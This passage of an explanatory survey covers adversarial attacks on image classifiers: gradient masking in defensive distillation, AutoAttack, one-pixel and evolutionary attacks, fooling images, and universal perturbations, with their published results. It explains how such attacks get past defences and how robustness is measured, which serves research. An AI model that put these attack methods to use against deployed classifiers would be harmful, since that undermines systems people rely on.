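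If an attack with a budget of 2 finds nothing, $d(x)$ could be 3 or 0.5. The failed attack shows that $d(x) > 2$ only if it would have found an error within that budget had one existed. Gradient searches don't guarantee this, so a lower bound needs a proof.

A proof would also show how loose an attack's bound is, but it takes a lot of computation. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) attacked ten MNIST images with Carlini and Wagner's method, then used a verification program called Reluplex to look for the provably closest error to each. Even with so few images, Reluplex ran out of time on some of the 90 cases.

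Researchers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under attack. If the attack misses an error on an image, that image still counts as correct, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of mistaking a failed attack for robustness involves a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network and recorded its probabilities for each training image, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". They used these probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size. In both rounds of training, they divided the logits by a number $T$, the *temperature*, before the softmax, and they set $T$ back to 1 after training.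 They hoped the second network would respond more smoothly to small changes in its input.

Papernot and colleagues tested an attack that alters a few pixels at a time. It reached its chosen label in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% on the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients that such attacks use by a factor of $10^{30}$, and they attributed the robustness to this.

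Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks with the same recipe, using $T = 100$, and attacked them in all three norms, succeeding in 100% of cases. On MNIST, with a random target, the average $L_2$ distance was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for the ordinary one. The average $L_\infty$ distances were 0.18 and 0.16. Distillation may have pushed errors slightly farther away, but not nearly as far as a drop in attack success from 95% to 0.5% suggests.

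The earlier attacks had failed because computers round very small numbers to zero. When a network is trained with its logits divided by 100, the logits grow about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. If two labels have logits 5 apart, the runner-up gets a probability of about 0.7%. If the logits are 100 times larger, it gets $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. The usual 32-bit format cannot hold a positive number much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient becomes zero too, and the attack has no direction to follow.

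Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so a network and its scaled-up copy give every image the same label and have exactly the same adversarial examples. An attack can still succeed on one and fail on the other. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network of this kind. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under a strong attack on the cross-entropy loss, which made it look almost immune. Adding other attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing its logits by a constant also made an ordinary gradient attack give a far more accurate estimate of its robustness.

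The same trick works against distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took the few-pixel attack, divided the logits by $T$ and made two other minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, altering 36 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary one. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

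Carlini and Wagner found further evidence when they varied the temperature and saw no relation between it and the distance to the errors their $L_2$ attack found (a correlation of −0.05). Papernot and colleagues had earlier found that attack success fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$, which looks like a defence getting stronger. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

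They also got past the defence without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, setting $\kappa$ to 40 so that the wrong label won by a wide margin, and practically all of those images also fooled the distilled network.

### Masked gradients

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the name *gradient masking* for defences that hide the gradient but leave the errors in place. The paper's attack used a substitute network to evade distillation, much as Carlini and Wagner did. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the inventors of distillation accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and attributed its early success to masking.

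It was a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker could not use directly, and the three researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They describe three ways in which a defence spoils the gradient:

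- **It makes the gradient missing or wrong.** One defence replaced each pixel value with a ten-digit code, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Moving the pixel to 0.68 leaves the code as it was, and the derivative is zero. The attackers ran the real code forwards but computed the gradient as if it were a smooth ramp.
- **It makes the gradient random.** Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack and called a stronger one "computationally impossible". By averaging the gradient over many random draws, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero.
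- **It makes the gradient vanish or explode.** Some defences clean up the image with a long chain of computations before classifying it, and the derivative shrinks to nothing or blows up along the chain. The attackers replaced the chain with an approximation, or rewrote the problem in other variables.

The pixel code's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. A network with adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the code had weakened the network while making it look much stronger. This was probably because the designers had trained it against their own, weaker attack. Adversarial training alone was one of the two defences whose claimed robustness the three researchers could not reduce.

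They also list five signs that an attack is not working properly:

- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success every time.

Most of these signs are metamorphic relations, with the attack as the program under test. For example, every image within 0.1 of the seed is also within 0.2 of it, so an attack that succeeds less often at 0.2 must be missing adversarial examples there. As with the exponential function, passing the check shows much less than failing it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that treating the five signs as a sufficient test had become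 a trend. They argue that the signs do not cover every case of masking, and they focus on defences that inject random noise into the network.

By then, designers had generally learned to test their own defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. They concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks at the time.

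### Standard suites and their reliability

Croce and Hein wanted at least a minimum standard that needs no tuning. The usual test was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step with a small step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, moves the image back inside the budget:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(x^{(k)},y\big)\Big).$$

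Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the result to the nearest allowed image. Croce and Hein attributed errors that PGD missed to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. They also designed a loss that divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this loss unchanged, so scaling them can no longer make its gradient vanish.

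AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, plus an attack that minimises distance and a random search that uses no gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. On all but one of 49 defended models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On one model with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, Auto-PGD left an accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the new loss.

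For one MNIST network in the collection, AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96% on robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and a proof gave a lower bound of 93.32%. The true value lies between them, assuming the altered digits keep their labels. Most of the other models had only an upper bound.

Those scores are now out of date, like the higher ones they replaced. A fixed model's best known robust accuracy can only fall as people try new attacks on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that had more than 120 defended models by 2022, allows for this. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's best known accuracy alongside its accuracy under AutoAttack.

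The result of a standard attack also depends on which implementation the tester runs. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They plotted how a model's accuracy falls as the budget grows, and scored each attack by how near its curve came to the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks had reached. A perfect score would therefore mean only that no other attack in the comparison had done better. On CIFAR-10, the implementation of Auto-PGD in the AdvLib software library scored 90.9%, while the one in the ART library scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two testers could therefore run Auto-PGD on the same model and reach very different estimates of its robustness.

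Masking still occurs, and it can appear in networks that weren't built as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on images from voting ballots whose confidence was so high that their gradients rounded to zero, the same numerical fault as in distillation. On another network, Auto-PGD did not grow steadily stronger as the budget increased, one of the five warning signs of masking. A modified version of Croce and Hein's loss avoided the fault.

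*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. The researchers replaced one defence's gradient with random noise and found that the attack did about as well as before. The gradient had evidently not helped the attack, and they attributed that defence's apparent robustness to masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, rates the handling of masking as "still evolving" and reports that no single procedure covers ordinary networks, randomised ones, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

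A smooth rise in loss during an attack may not show whether the attack worked. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify pictures of clothing and recorded all 20 steps of PGD for 3,000 images per network. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their robust accuracies differed substantially, but their average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients were much alike. The number of steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly. This is a small experiment by one researcher on one simple design, and Durgule recommends such measurements only as a supplement to robust accuracy.

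## Evolutionary attacks and what their search covers

Testers often have no access to gradients. A company may offer its classifier only through an interface that returns labels and probabilities, and backpropagation rarely works through a driving simulator. An evolutionary algorithm can still search for failures because it only needs to run the system and score the result. It keeps a *population* of candidate inputs and gives each one a *fitness* score based on the model's outputs, such as the probability of a chosen wrong label. It then creates new candidates by altering or combining existing ones, keeps those that score better, and repeats the process for many generations.

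A population can also hold many different failures at once. Some researchers therefore use evolutionary search to survey where a model fails, which is a broader task than finding one error near one seed.

### One pixel, five numbers

The attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) can change a single pixel of a photograph by any amount, which is an $L_0$ budget of one with no $L_\infty$ limit. Changing one pixel in 1,024 will hardly ever change what a photograph shows, so keeping the original label is fairly safe.

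Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and improves them by *differential evolution*, which makes a new candidate $v$ from three existing ones picked at random:

$$v = a + 0.5\,(b - c).$$

The paper prints a plus sign between $b$ and $c$ but describes the formula as the usual one, which has a minus sign. Take $a = (10, 12, 200, 30, 40)$, $b = (20, 8, 250, 90, 0)$ and $c = (16, 10, 150, 50, 60)$. Half the difference between $b$ and $c$ is $(2, -1, 50, 20, -30)$. Adding this to $a$ gives $v = (12, 11, 250, 50, 10)$, a red dot in column 12, row 11. The new candidate competes with only one old candidate and replaces it if the new one has higher fitness. One good candidate therefore cannot quickly crowd out the rest, so the population stays varied.

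With 400 new candidates per generation and at most 100 generations, a run tries up to about 40,000 changes. A 32 by 32 pixel photograph has $1{,}024 \times 256^3$, or about 17 billion, possible one-pixel changes. Even when the attack changes only one pixel, a full run checks about two in a million possibilities, so a failed run is weak evidence that no one-pixel change would fool the model.

Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images that they could move to at least one other class.

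| Network | Kaggle images, evolution | Kaggle images, random search | Original test images, evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The paper's headline figure of 68.36% is the average of the first column. The images in that column came from a version of the test set on the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred and rotated pictures and some that already had a few bad pixels. The researchers also kept images that the networks misclassified before the attack, and treated the network's answer as the true label. The networks were 85% to 88% accurate on this set, so about one starting image in seven or eight was already misclassified, and some attacks counted as successes may have corrected a mistake. On the original test images, using only those the networks had classified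 correctly, the average was about 30%.

For ImageNet, the figure is 16.04% against AlexNet, an older network. It comes from 150 images, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

The random-search column is the most interesting one here. Evolution succeeded about equally often against AllConv and VGG16, but random changes worked three times as often against AllConv. A search that is good at finding rare failures hides how rare they are. (It's unclear how hard the random search tried. The paper mentions both 100 attempts per image and the same 80,000 evaluations as for evolution.)

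Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured this more directly. They attacked a ResNet, a much deeper network, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded on 33% of them. For each success, they tried the same colour change at other pixels of the same image. It worked only 3.1% of the time at a random pixel, but 31.3% of the time at a pixel next to the original. The failures seem to form small patches, which fits the way these networks process neighbouring pixels together. The 33% success rate does not measure how often a camera with one faulty pixel would cause an error.

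### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

The one-pixel attack searches only images that differ from a real photograph by one pixel. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, didn't start from real photographs and evolved images that a network would label with high confidence. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures.

They stored the images in two ways. The *direct encoding* lists every pixel value, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. Mutation changes some of these numbers at random, and the results look like television static. The *indirect encoding* stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Evolution changes the network's connections and functions. A network that passes the horizontal position through a bell curve, for example, can produce a symmetric picture. Users of the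 website PicBreeder had evolved recognisable pictures with such networks by repeatedly picking the images they liked.

Nguyen and colleagues used an algorithm called *MAP-Elites* to find images that fool the classifier for every class in a single search. It keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored one in every class where it scores higher, so a descendant of the best "starfish" might become the best "baseball".

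On MNIST, both encodings produced images that a network with a test error of 0.94% labelled with 99.99% confidence. The direct encoding needed fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, AlexNet's median confidence in the direct encoding's images was only 22% after 20,000 generations, though for 45 of the thousand classes the search had found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88% in 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. Nguyen and colleagues open their paper with examples from both encodings that all scored at least 99.6%. People would not recognise the objects unprompted, although someone told that an image is the "baseball" may notice red stitching on white.

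One defence is to add a "fooling images" class and retrain the network. This failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining on them, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The defence worked better on ImageNet, where a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the extra class. It had evidently learned to detect the drawing method, which may not help against images made in another way. For example, Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by following the gradient, and these look different from the evolved ones.

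What the network got wrong is debatable. There is no seed with a recorded label, and none of the available classes is right, so it could not have answered correctly. Its confidence seems wrong, since a network that gave each of the thousand classes 0.1% would have done as well as it could. A tester who takes this view needs a rule for how much confidence is too much, and can't get one from a correct label $c(x)$. Alternatively, the tester can add "none of these" to the correct answers. Then every image that depicts nothing counts as a failure for a network without that option, even at 1% confidence.

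For some of the evolved images, it is even less clear that the model's label is wrong. People can see the strawberry, the bagel or the chain-link fence once they know the class, and a university art museum accepted some of the images for a competition. If a museum visitor might also call a picture a strawberry, it would be harsh to mark that label wrong.

The choice of definition hardly affects the digit reader's failure rate, because $P$ gives static almost no weight. It matters more where someone may submit such an image on purpose, as with the face-recognising security cameras that Nguyen and colleagues mention. They explain the high confidence by saying that a classifier learns how likely each label is given an image, but not how likely the image is. It divides the whole space of possible images among its labels, and most of that space is far from any training example. A model that also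 estimated $P(x)$ could be less confident where $P(x)$ is low, but they did not think the generative models of 2014 were good enough to do this for ImageNet.

### Filling a map of features

The cells in a MAP-Elites archive can also stand for combinations of features, such as "thin and leaning left". The case that evolutionary search covers an input space is strongest for this kind of archive. A thousand failures may all come from one weakness, but a filled grid shows that failures occur among many different kinds of input.

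An earlier tool, DeepJanus, already rewarded variety. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes how it evolves pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one on which it fails. The pairs trace a frontier where failures begin. In early runs that did not reward inputs for differing from earlier finds, the search stayed within a tiny part of that frontier.

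They tried it on two versions of a driving model in a simulator. For the better version, 141 of the 142 failing roads had bends tighter than US highway guidelines recommend for the car's speed. For the worse one, trained on a single wavy road, 173 of 229 did. So the better model left its lane almost only on roads that break the guidelines, which is useful to know and which a test error would not reveal. However, the finding covers only the shapes of flat two-lane roads on a clear day, and the search may have missed acceptable roads on which the car fails.

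*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a map. Three of the researchers looked at handwritten digits and named four features that seemed to matter: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then tried to find a formula to measure each one. The number of light pixels matched their ratings of boldness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. Their best formula for smoothness had a correlation of 0.05 with their ratings, so they dropped that feature.

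DeepHyperion builds a grid from two features at a time, with up to 25 cells on each side. It mutates digits stored as curves and keeps one image per cell, the one that the classifier gets most badly wrong or, if it gets none wrong, comes closest to getting wrong. An hour's search from 900 images of the digit five found an average of 7,292 failing images on the grid for rotation and boldness, compared with 111 for the gradient-based tool DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. Every grid had failures in more than 100 cells.

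The researchers also report a "misbehaviour probability" for each cell. It is the share of the images generated for that cell that failed, and in several regions it was above 80%. Thin fives that lean left were one such region. It would be easy to read this as the chance that the classifier misreads a thin, left-leaning five, but the search breeds its images from the worst ones it has already found. The failure rate divides over the cells like this:

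$$p = \sum_{\text{cells}} P(\text{cell}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{cell}).$$

The map gives neither factor, because it does not show how often such digits appear in the mail, and its 80% applies to digits bred by the evolutionary search, not to natural ones.

Zohdinasab and colleagues report that the classifier's test accuracy is 99.8%, or about 20 errors in 10,000 images. If it misclassified 80% of the natural digits in the worst cells, those cells could hold at most 25 of the test images. Either almost nobody writes such digits, or the classifier recognizes people's thin, left-leaning fives much more easily than the evolved ones. Some of the evolved digits may no longer be fives, since the researchers note that bold ones with a closed loop can pass for a 6 or a 9.

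A filled cell also gives no information about features that are not on the axes. A crossed seven has a few more light pixels than a plain one, so it falls in the same cell as a slightly bolder plain seven. Each cell keeps only one image, so a tester could fill the whole map for sevens without ever trying a crossbar, and would then miss the failure region from the postal example.

Automating the choice of features changes the map but doesn't remove this limit. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) groups existing data into clusters of similar inputs, 90 of them for MNIST, without anyone having to name a feature. Its map of MNIST differed substantially from DeepHyperion's, so a test set that covers one map well may leave gaps in the other. De Vita and colleagues tested whether the clusters isolate faults by using deliberately damaged networks. On average, clusters with about 9% of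 the test data were enough to expose the damage, while random selections of the same size exposed it 65% of the time. The comparison favors the clusters, because De Vita and colleagues ranked them by how many inputs that exposed the damage they contained before choosing any. Clusters of existing data also can't include a kind of digit that the data lacks.

Researchers have since applied MAP-Elites to language models. For example, *DéjàQ* uses it to evolve training questions, and *Diverse Prompts* (2025) uses it to evolve prompts. In the *Diverse Prompts* experiments, MAP-Elites filled over 60% of the chosen feature space with high-quality prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 for random search. On one logic task, coverage was high when every prompt counted but only 20% when only good prompts counted, so the coverage percentage depends on which prompts count as well as on the feature axes.

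### Evolution or gradients

Evolutionary attacks need less access to the model than gradient-based attacks do. The one-pixel attack uses only the probabilities that a classifier returns, and DeepJanus can score a whole simulated drive by how far the car strays from its lane. DLFuzz could not take part in the driving test because it alters single camera frames. Masked gradients are also less of an obstacle to evolutionary attacks, but the rounding that protected distilled networks can still stop them. If the computer stores a probability of zero for the target label whichever pixel changes, all candidates have the same fitness, so selection cannot favor any of them.

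Evolutionary attacks don't always need more computation than gradient attacks. The one-pixel attack needed 12,400 to 25,600 runs of the network per image on average. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient, but Carlini and Wagner's search could take 200,000 gradient steps. The number of values to search matters more. Evolution works well on the five numbers that define a one-pixel change. With 196,608 independent pixel values, the effects of most random mutations cancel out, as they do with coin-flip noise, which probably explains why evolving static images worked so poorly on ImageNet. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence on the same kind of network.

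Each method also tends to find certain kinds of failure. Pixel gradients lead to noise-like errors close to the seed. Evolution finds images that are easy to produce with its encoding. Depending on the encoding, these may be static, repeating patterns or redrawn pen strokes.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, combine elements of both. Their tool, Detect, uses an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which each control a single visible feature, such as eyebrows or skin colour. It uses gradients (or small trial changes, where there is no gradient) to find the settings that most affect the classifier, and alters them one at a time. A model that takes both images and text as input then classifies the altered feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If changing the eyebrows strongly affects a classifier that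 detects glasses, Detect reports a failure, even if the classifier's answer is still right. The tester no longer has to list the features in advance, but Detect can only vary features the generator learned to draw, and Chen and colleagues train the generator on the same kind of data as the classifier.

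## Universal perturbations: a rate measured on altered images

The attacks described so far search for failures one seed at a time or generate them from earlier failures, so they do not produce a failure rate. A *universal perturbation* is a single fixed pattern $v$ that changes a model's answer on most images when added to them. It is a harder case because its definition includes a probability over natural images.

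Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions. In the present notation they are

$$\|v\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of natural images, and $\delta$ is now the maximum share of images that may keep their predicted label, rather than a perturbation. The probability in the second condition is the *fooling rate*, the share of images whose predicted label changes when $v$ is added.

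### Building one pattern for many images

The algorithm needs a set of images, a budget and a target rate.

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take an image $x_i$. If the network already gives $x_i + v$ a different label from $x_i$, go to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push that changes the label of $x_i + v$. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, a gradient attack on single images, to approximate it.)
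4. Add the push to $v$, then move $v$ back inside the budget. In $L_\infty$, this means cutting each pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$.
5. After a pass through all the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

A push that changes the label of the fiftieth image could undo the label change on the third, and the procedure has no step to prevent this. The procedure works only if the pushes for different images are largely compatible.

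Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a universal perturbation $v$ from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs and added it to 50,000 validation photographs that the algorithm had not used. The $L_\infty$ budget was 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The last column of the table shows the results of adding the pattern built for VGG-19 to the images given to each network.

| Network | Own pattern, 10,000 building images | Own pattern, 50,000 new images | VGG-19's pattern, new images |
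|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

The rates on new images are at most two percentage points below those on the images used to build the patterns, so the patterns hardly overfit. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation set.

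Retraining helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on a mixture in which about half the images carried one of ten universal perturbations. A new perturbation built for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

### Sampling x and sampling x + v

These fooling rates are statistically sound. The researchers fixed $v$ before testing it on the 50,000 validation photographs, so the usual margin of error applies as long as those photographs are a fair sample of $\mu$. For GoogLeNet, the rate is 78.9% ± 0.4%.

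But the network gives its new answers for $x+v$. Adding $v$ to images drawn at random from $P$ produces a random sample from a different distribution, $P_v$. The fooling rate describes how the model behaves on $P_v$, and it applies to the post office's mail only if something adds $v$ to the scans. A saboteur could do that by sticking a patterned film to the scanner's glass.

The two distributions can give very different error rates for the same network. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 76.13% on the ordinary images and 13.67% on the same images with a perturbation built by the 2016 algorithm. The error rates were therefore about 24% and 86%, each correct for its own distribution.

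Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs in use carry $v$, whatever they depict. The overall failure rate is then

$$(1-q)\,p + q\,p_v ,$$

where $p$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and $p_v$ the error rate on inputs with $v$ added. With ResNet-50's figures and $q = 1\%$, the overall rate rises from 23.9% to 24.5%. If one input in 10,000 carries $v$, the rise is less than a hundredth of a point. If an attacker controls the camera, $q$ may be 1 and the failure rate 86%. The experiment measures $p_v$ very well but gives no information about $q$, which depends on who can reach the inputs and what they want. A tester can't get $p$ by reweighting the altered images either, because images carrying $v$ have almost no probability under $P$.

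A faulty sensor could also add the same pattern to every image, but it would match $v$ only by coincidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the universal perturbation changed about 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random vectors of the same $L_2$ length changed only 10%. A real sensor fault, such as a stripe or a dead column, is not a random vector, so a tester worried about one should record its pattern and add it to the test images.

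### Changed labels and wrong labels

The fooling rate is the share of images for which the perturbation changes the network's label. As with the one-pixel attack, some of these changes may correct a mistake. Where the label does not change, the network may already have been wrong about the original image.

If the error rate on the unaltered images is $e$, the fooling rate is $F$, and $v$ does not change the correct labels, then the error rate on the altered images lies between $F - e$ and $F + e$ (and cannot exceed 100%). For a network with $e = 24\%$ and $F = 80\%$, the range is 56% to 100%. The low end would require every original mistake to become a correct answer, which is very unlikely with a thousand classes. Still, reading "80% fooled" as "80% wrong" assumes an error rate that the experiment did not measure.

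The literature encourages reading the fooling rate as an error rate. *Universal adversarial perturbations* defines the rate by changed labels but often describes the images as misclassified. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the percentage of adversarial images on which the prediction is incorrect. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses a third measure, the attack success rate, which is the drop in the model's score divided by its original score.

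These measures can differ a lot for the same result. When ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 13.67%, its error rate rose to 86.3% and the relative drop in accuracy was 82.0%. From the accuracies alone, we can infer only that at least 62.5% of the labels changed.

### Why the same pattern works on most images

An altered image changes label when it crosses the network's *decision boundary*, the surface where two labels tie for the highest score. The shortest push across the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the push's direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image.

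If the decision boundary were oriented in unrelated directions near different images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise that changes most labels. For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put that length at around 20,000 in $L_2$, ten times the length of their universal perturbation. They therefore collected the shortest label-changing perturbations for many images and looked for directions they shared. A random vector from the space spanned by the 100 strongest shared directions changed nearly 38% of the labels on other images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector and 85% for the universal perturbation.

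*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up paper by the same group, tries to explain the remaining gap. It first assumes that the boundary is flat near each image, and scales distances so that every image is 1 away from the boundary. If all the shortest pushes lie in a space of $m$ dimensions, some vector of length $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ (where $e$ is now 2.718…) changes the label of all but a share $\delta$ of the images when either added or subtracted. For $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the length is 165, which is too long to explain the small perturbations that the algorithm finds.

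They then let the boundary curve. Suppose there are $m$ directions along which the boundary bends around most images, like the wall of a bowl with the image inside, with a curvature of at least $\kappa$. A step in such a direction reaches the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat. They prove that a universal perturbation exists with length at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} .$$

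With the same $m$ and $\delta$ and an invented curvature of 0.1, this comes to 5.6.

The proof also shows that a random vector from the curved directions will usually work as a universal perturbation, which gives a way to construct one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, by estimating the curved directions from 100 training images and drawing random vectors from them. The vectors changed the network's labels on nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needs at least 2,000 images. The boundary was nearly flat in random directions from the whole image space.

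This would also explain why retraining stalled. If many different vectors from the curved directions can fool a network, one that has learned to resist ten of them is still vulnerable to others. Shuffling the images used to build the perturbation makes the 2016 algorithm return a quite different pattern. The curved directions of different networks also partly overlap, which fits the last column of the table.

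Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connect these directions to ordinary performance. They kept only the part of each image that lies along the most curved directions. In many cases, fairly few directions were enough for the networks to classify almost as well as before, while the flattest directions contributed little. One direction they found on CIFAR-10 looks like faint diamond stripes. Adding the stripes to almost any picture, such as one of a deer, made the network label it "frog".

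Universal perturbations reveal something about how a network handles natural images. The network raises its score for "frog" when an image contains more of a certain pattern, whether the pattern came from a frog or from an attacker. This makes the weakness hard to remove without losing accuracy. When Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, the fooling rate of perturbations computed beforehand for individual images fell from 100% to 42%, but the network's accuracy also fell, from 58% to 48%. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the fooling rate to 88%.

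A more recent explanation, from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), is that networks represent unrelated features along overlapping directions, so changing one feature also shifts others that affect the label. The paper finds that ordinary gradient attacks exploit this overlap, and it considers shared geometry between models as a possible reason that attacks transfer.

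### Recent vision and multimodal models

Better search has raised the fooling rates on the older networks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the 2016 design, with 10,000 images for building $v$, 50,000 test images and the same budget. Before each update of $v$, its method slightly adjusts the network and the images to make the labels harder to change. The fooling rate averaged 95.9% over five networks, compared with 82.5% for the 2016 method. Each rate is accurate for its own $v$ but, as with single-image attacks, is only a lower limit on the rate for the worst $v$.

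Most of the networks in those experiments are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Newer vision models are often transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them with one another. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on transformers. In the experiments by Çağatan and colleagues, this depended on the method. An attack called Fast Feature Fool, which needs at most one image, hardly affected their transformers. The 2016 algorithm reduced one transformer's accuracy from 76.7% to 2.2% and another's from 78.0% to 8.5%. A third attack reduced all four transformers to exactly 0.10%. I would not put much weight on that figure, because a network that gave every image the same label would also score 0.10%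 on ImageNet's thousand equally sized classes.

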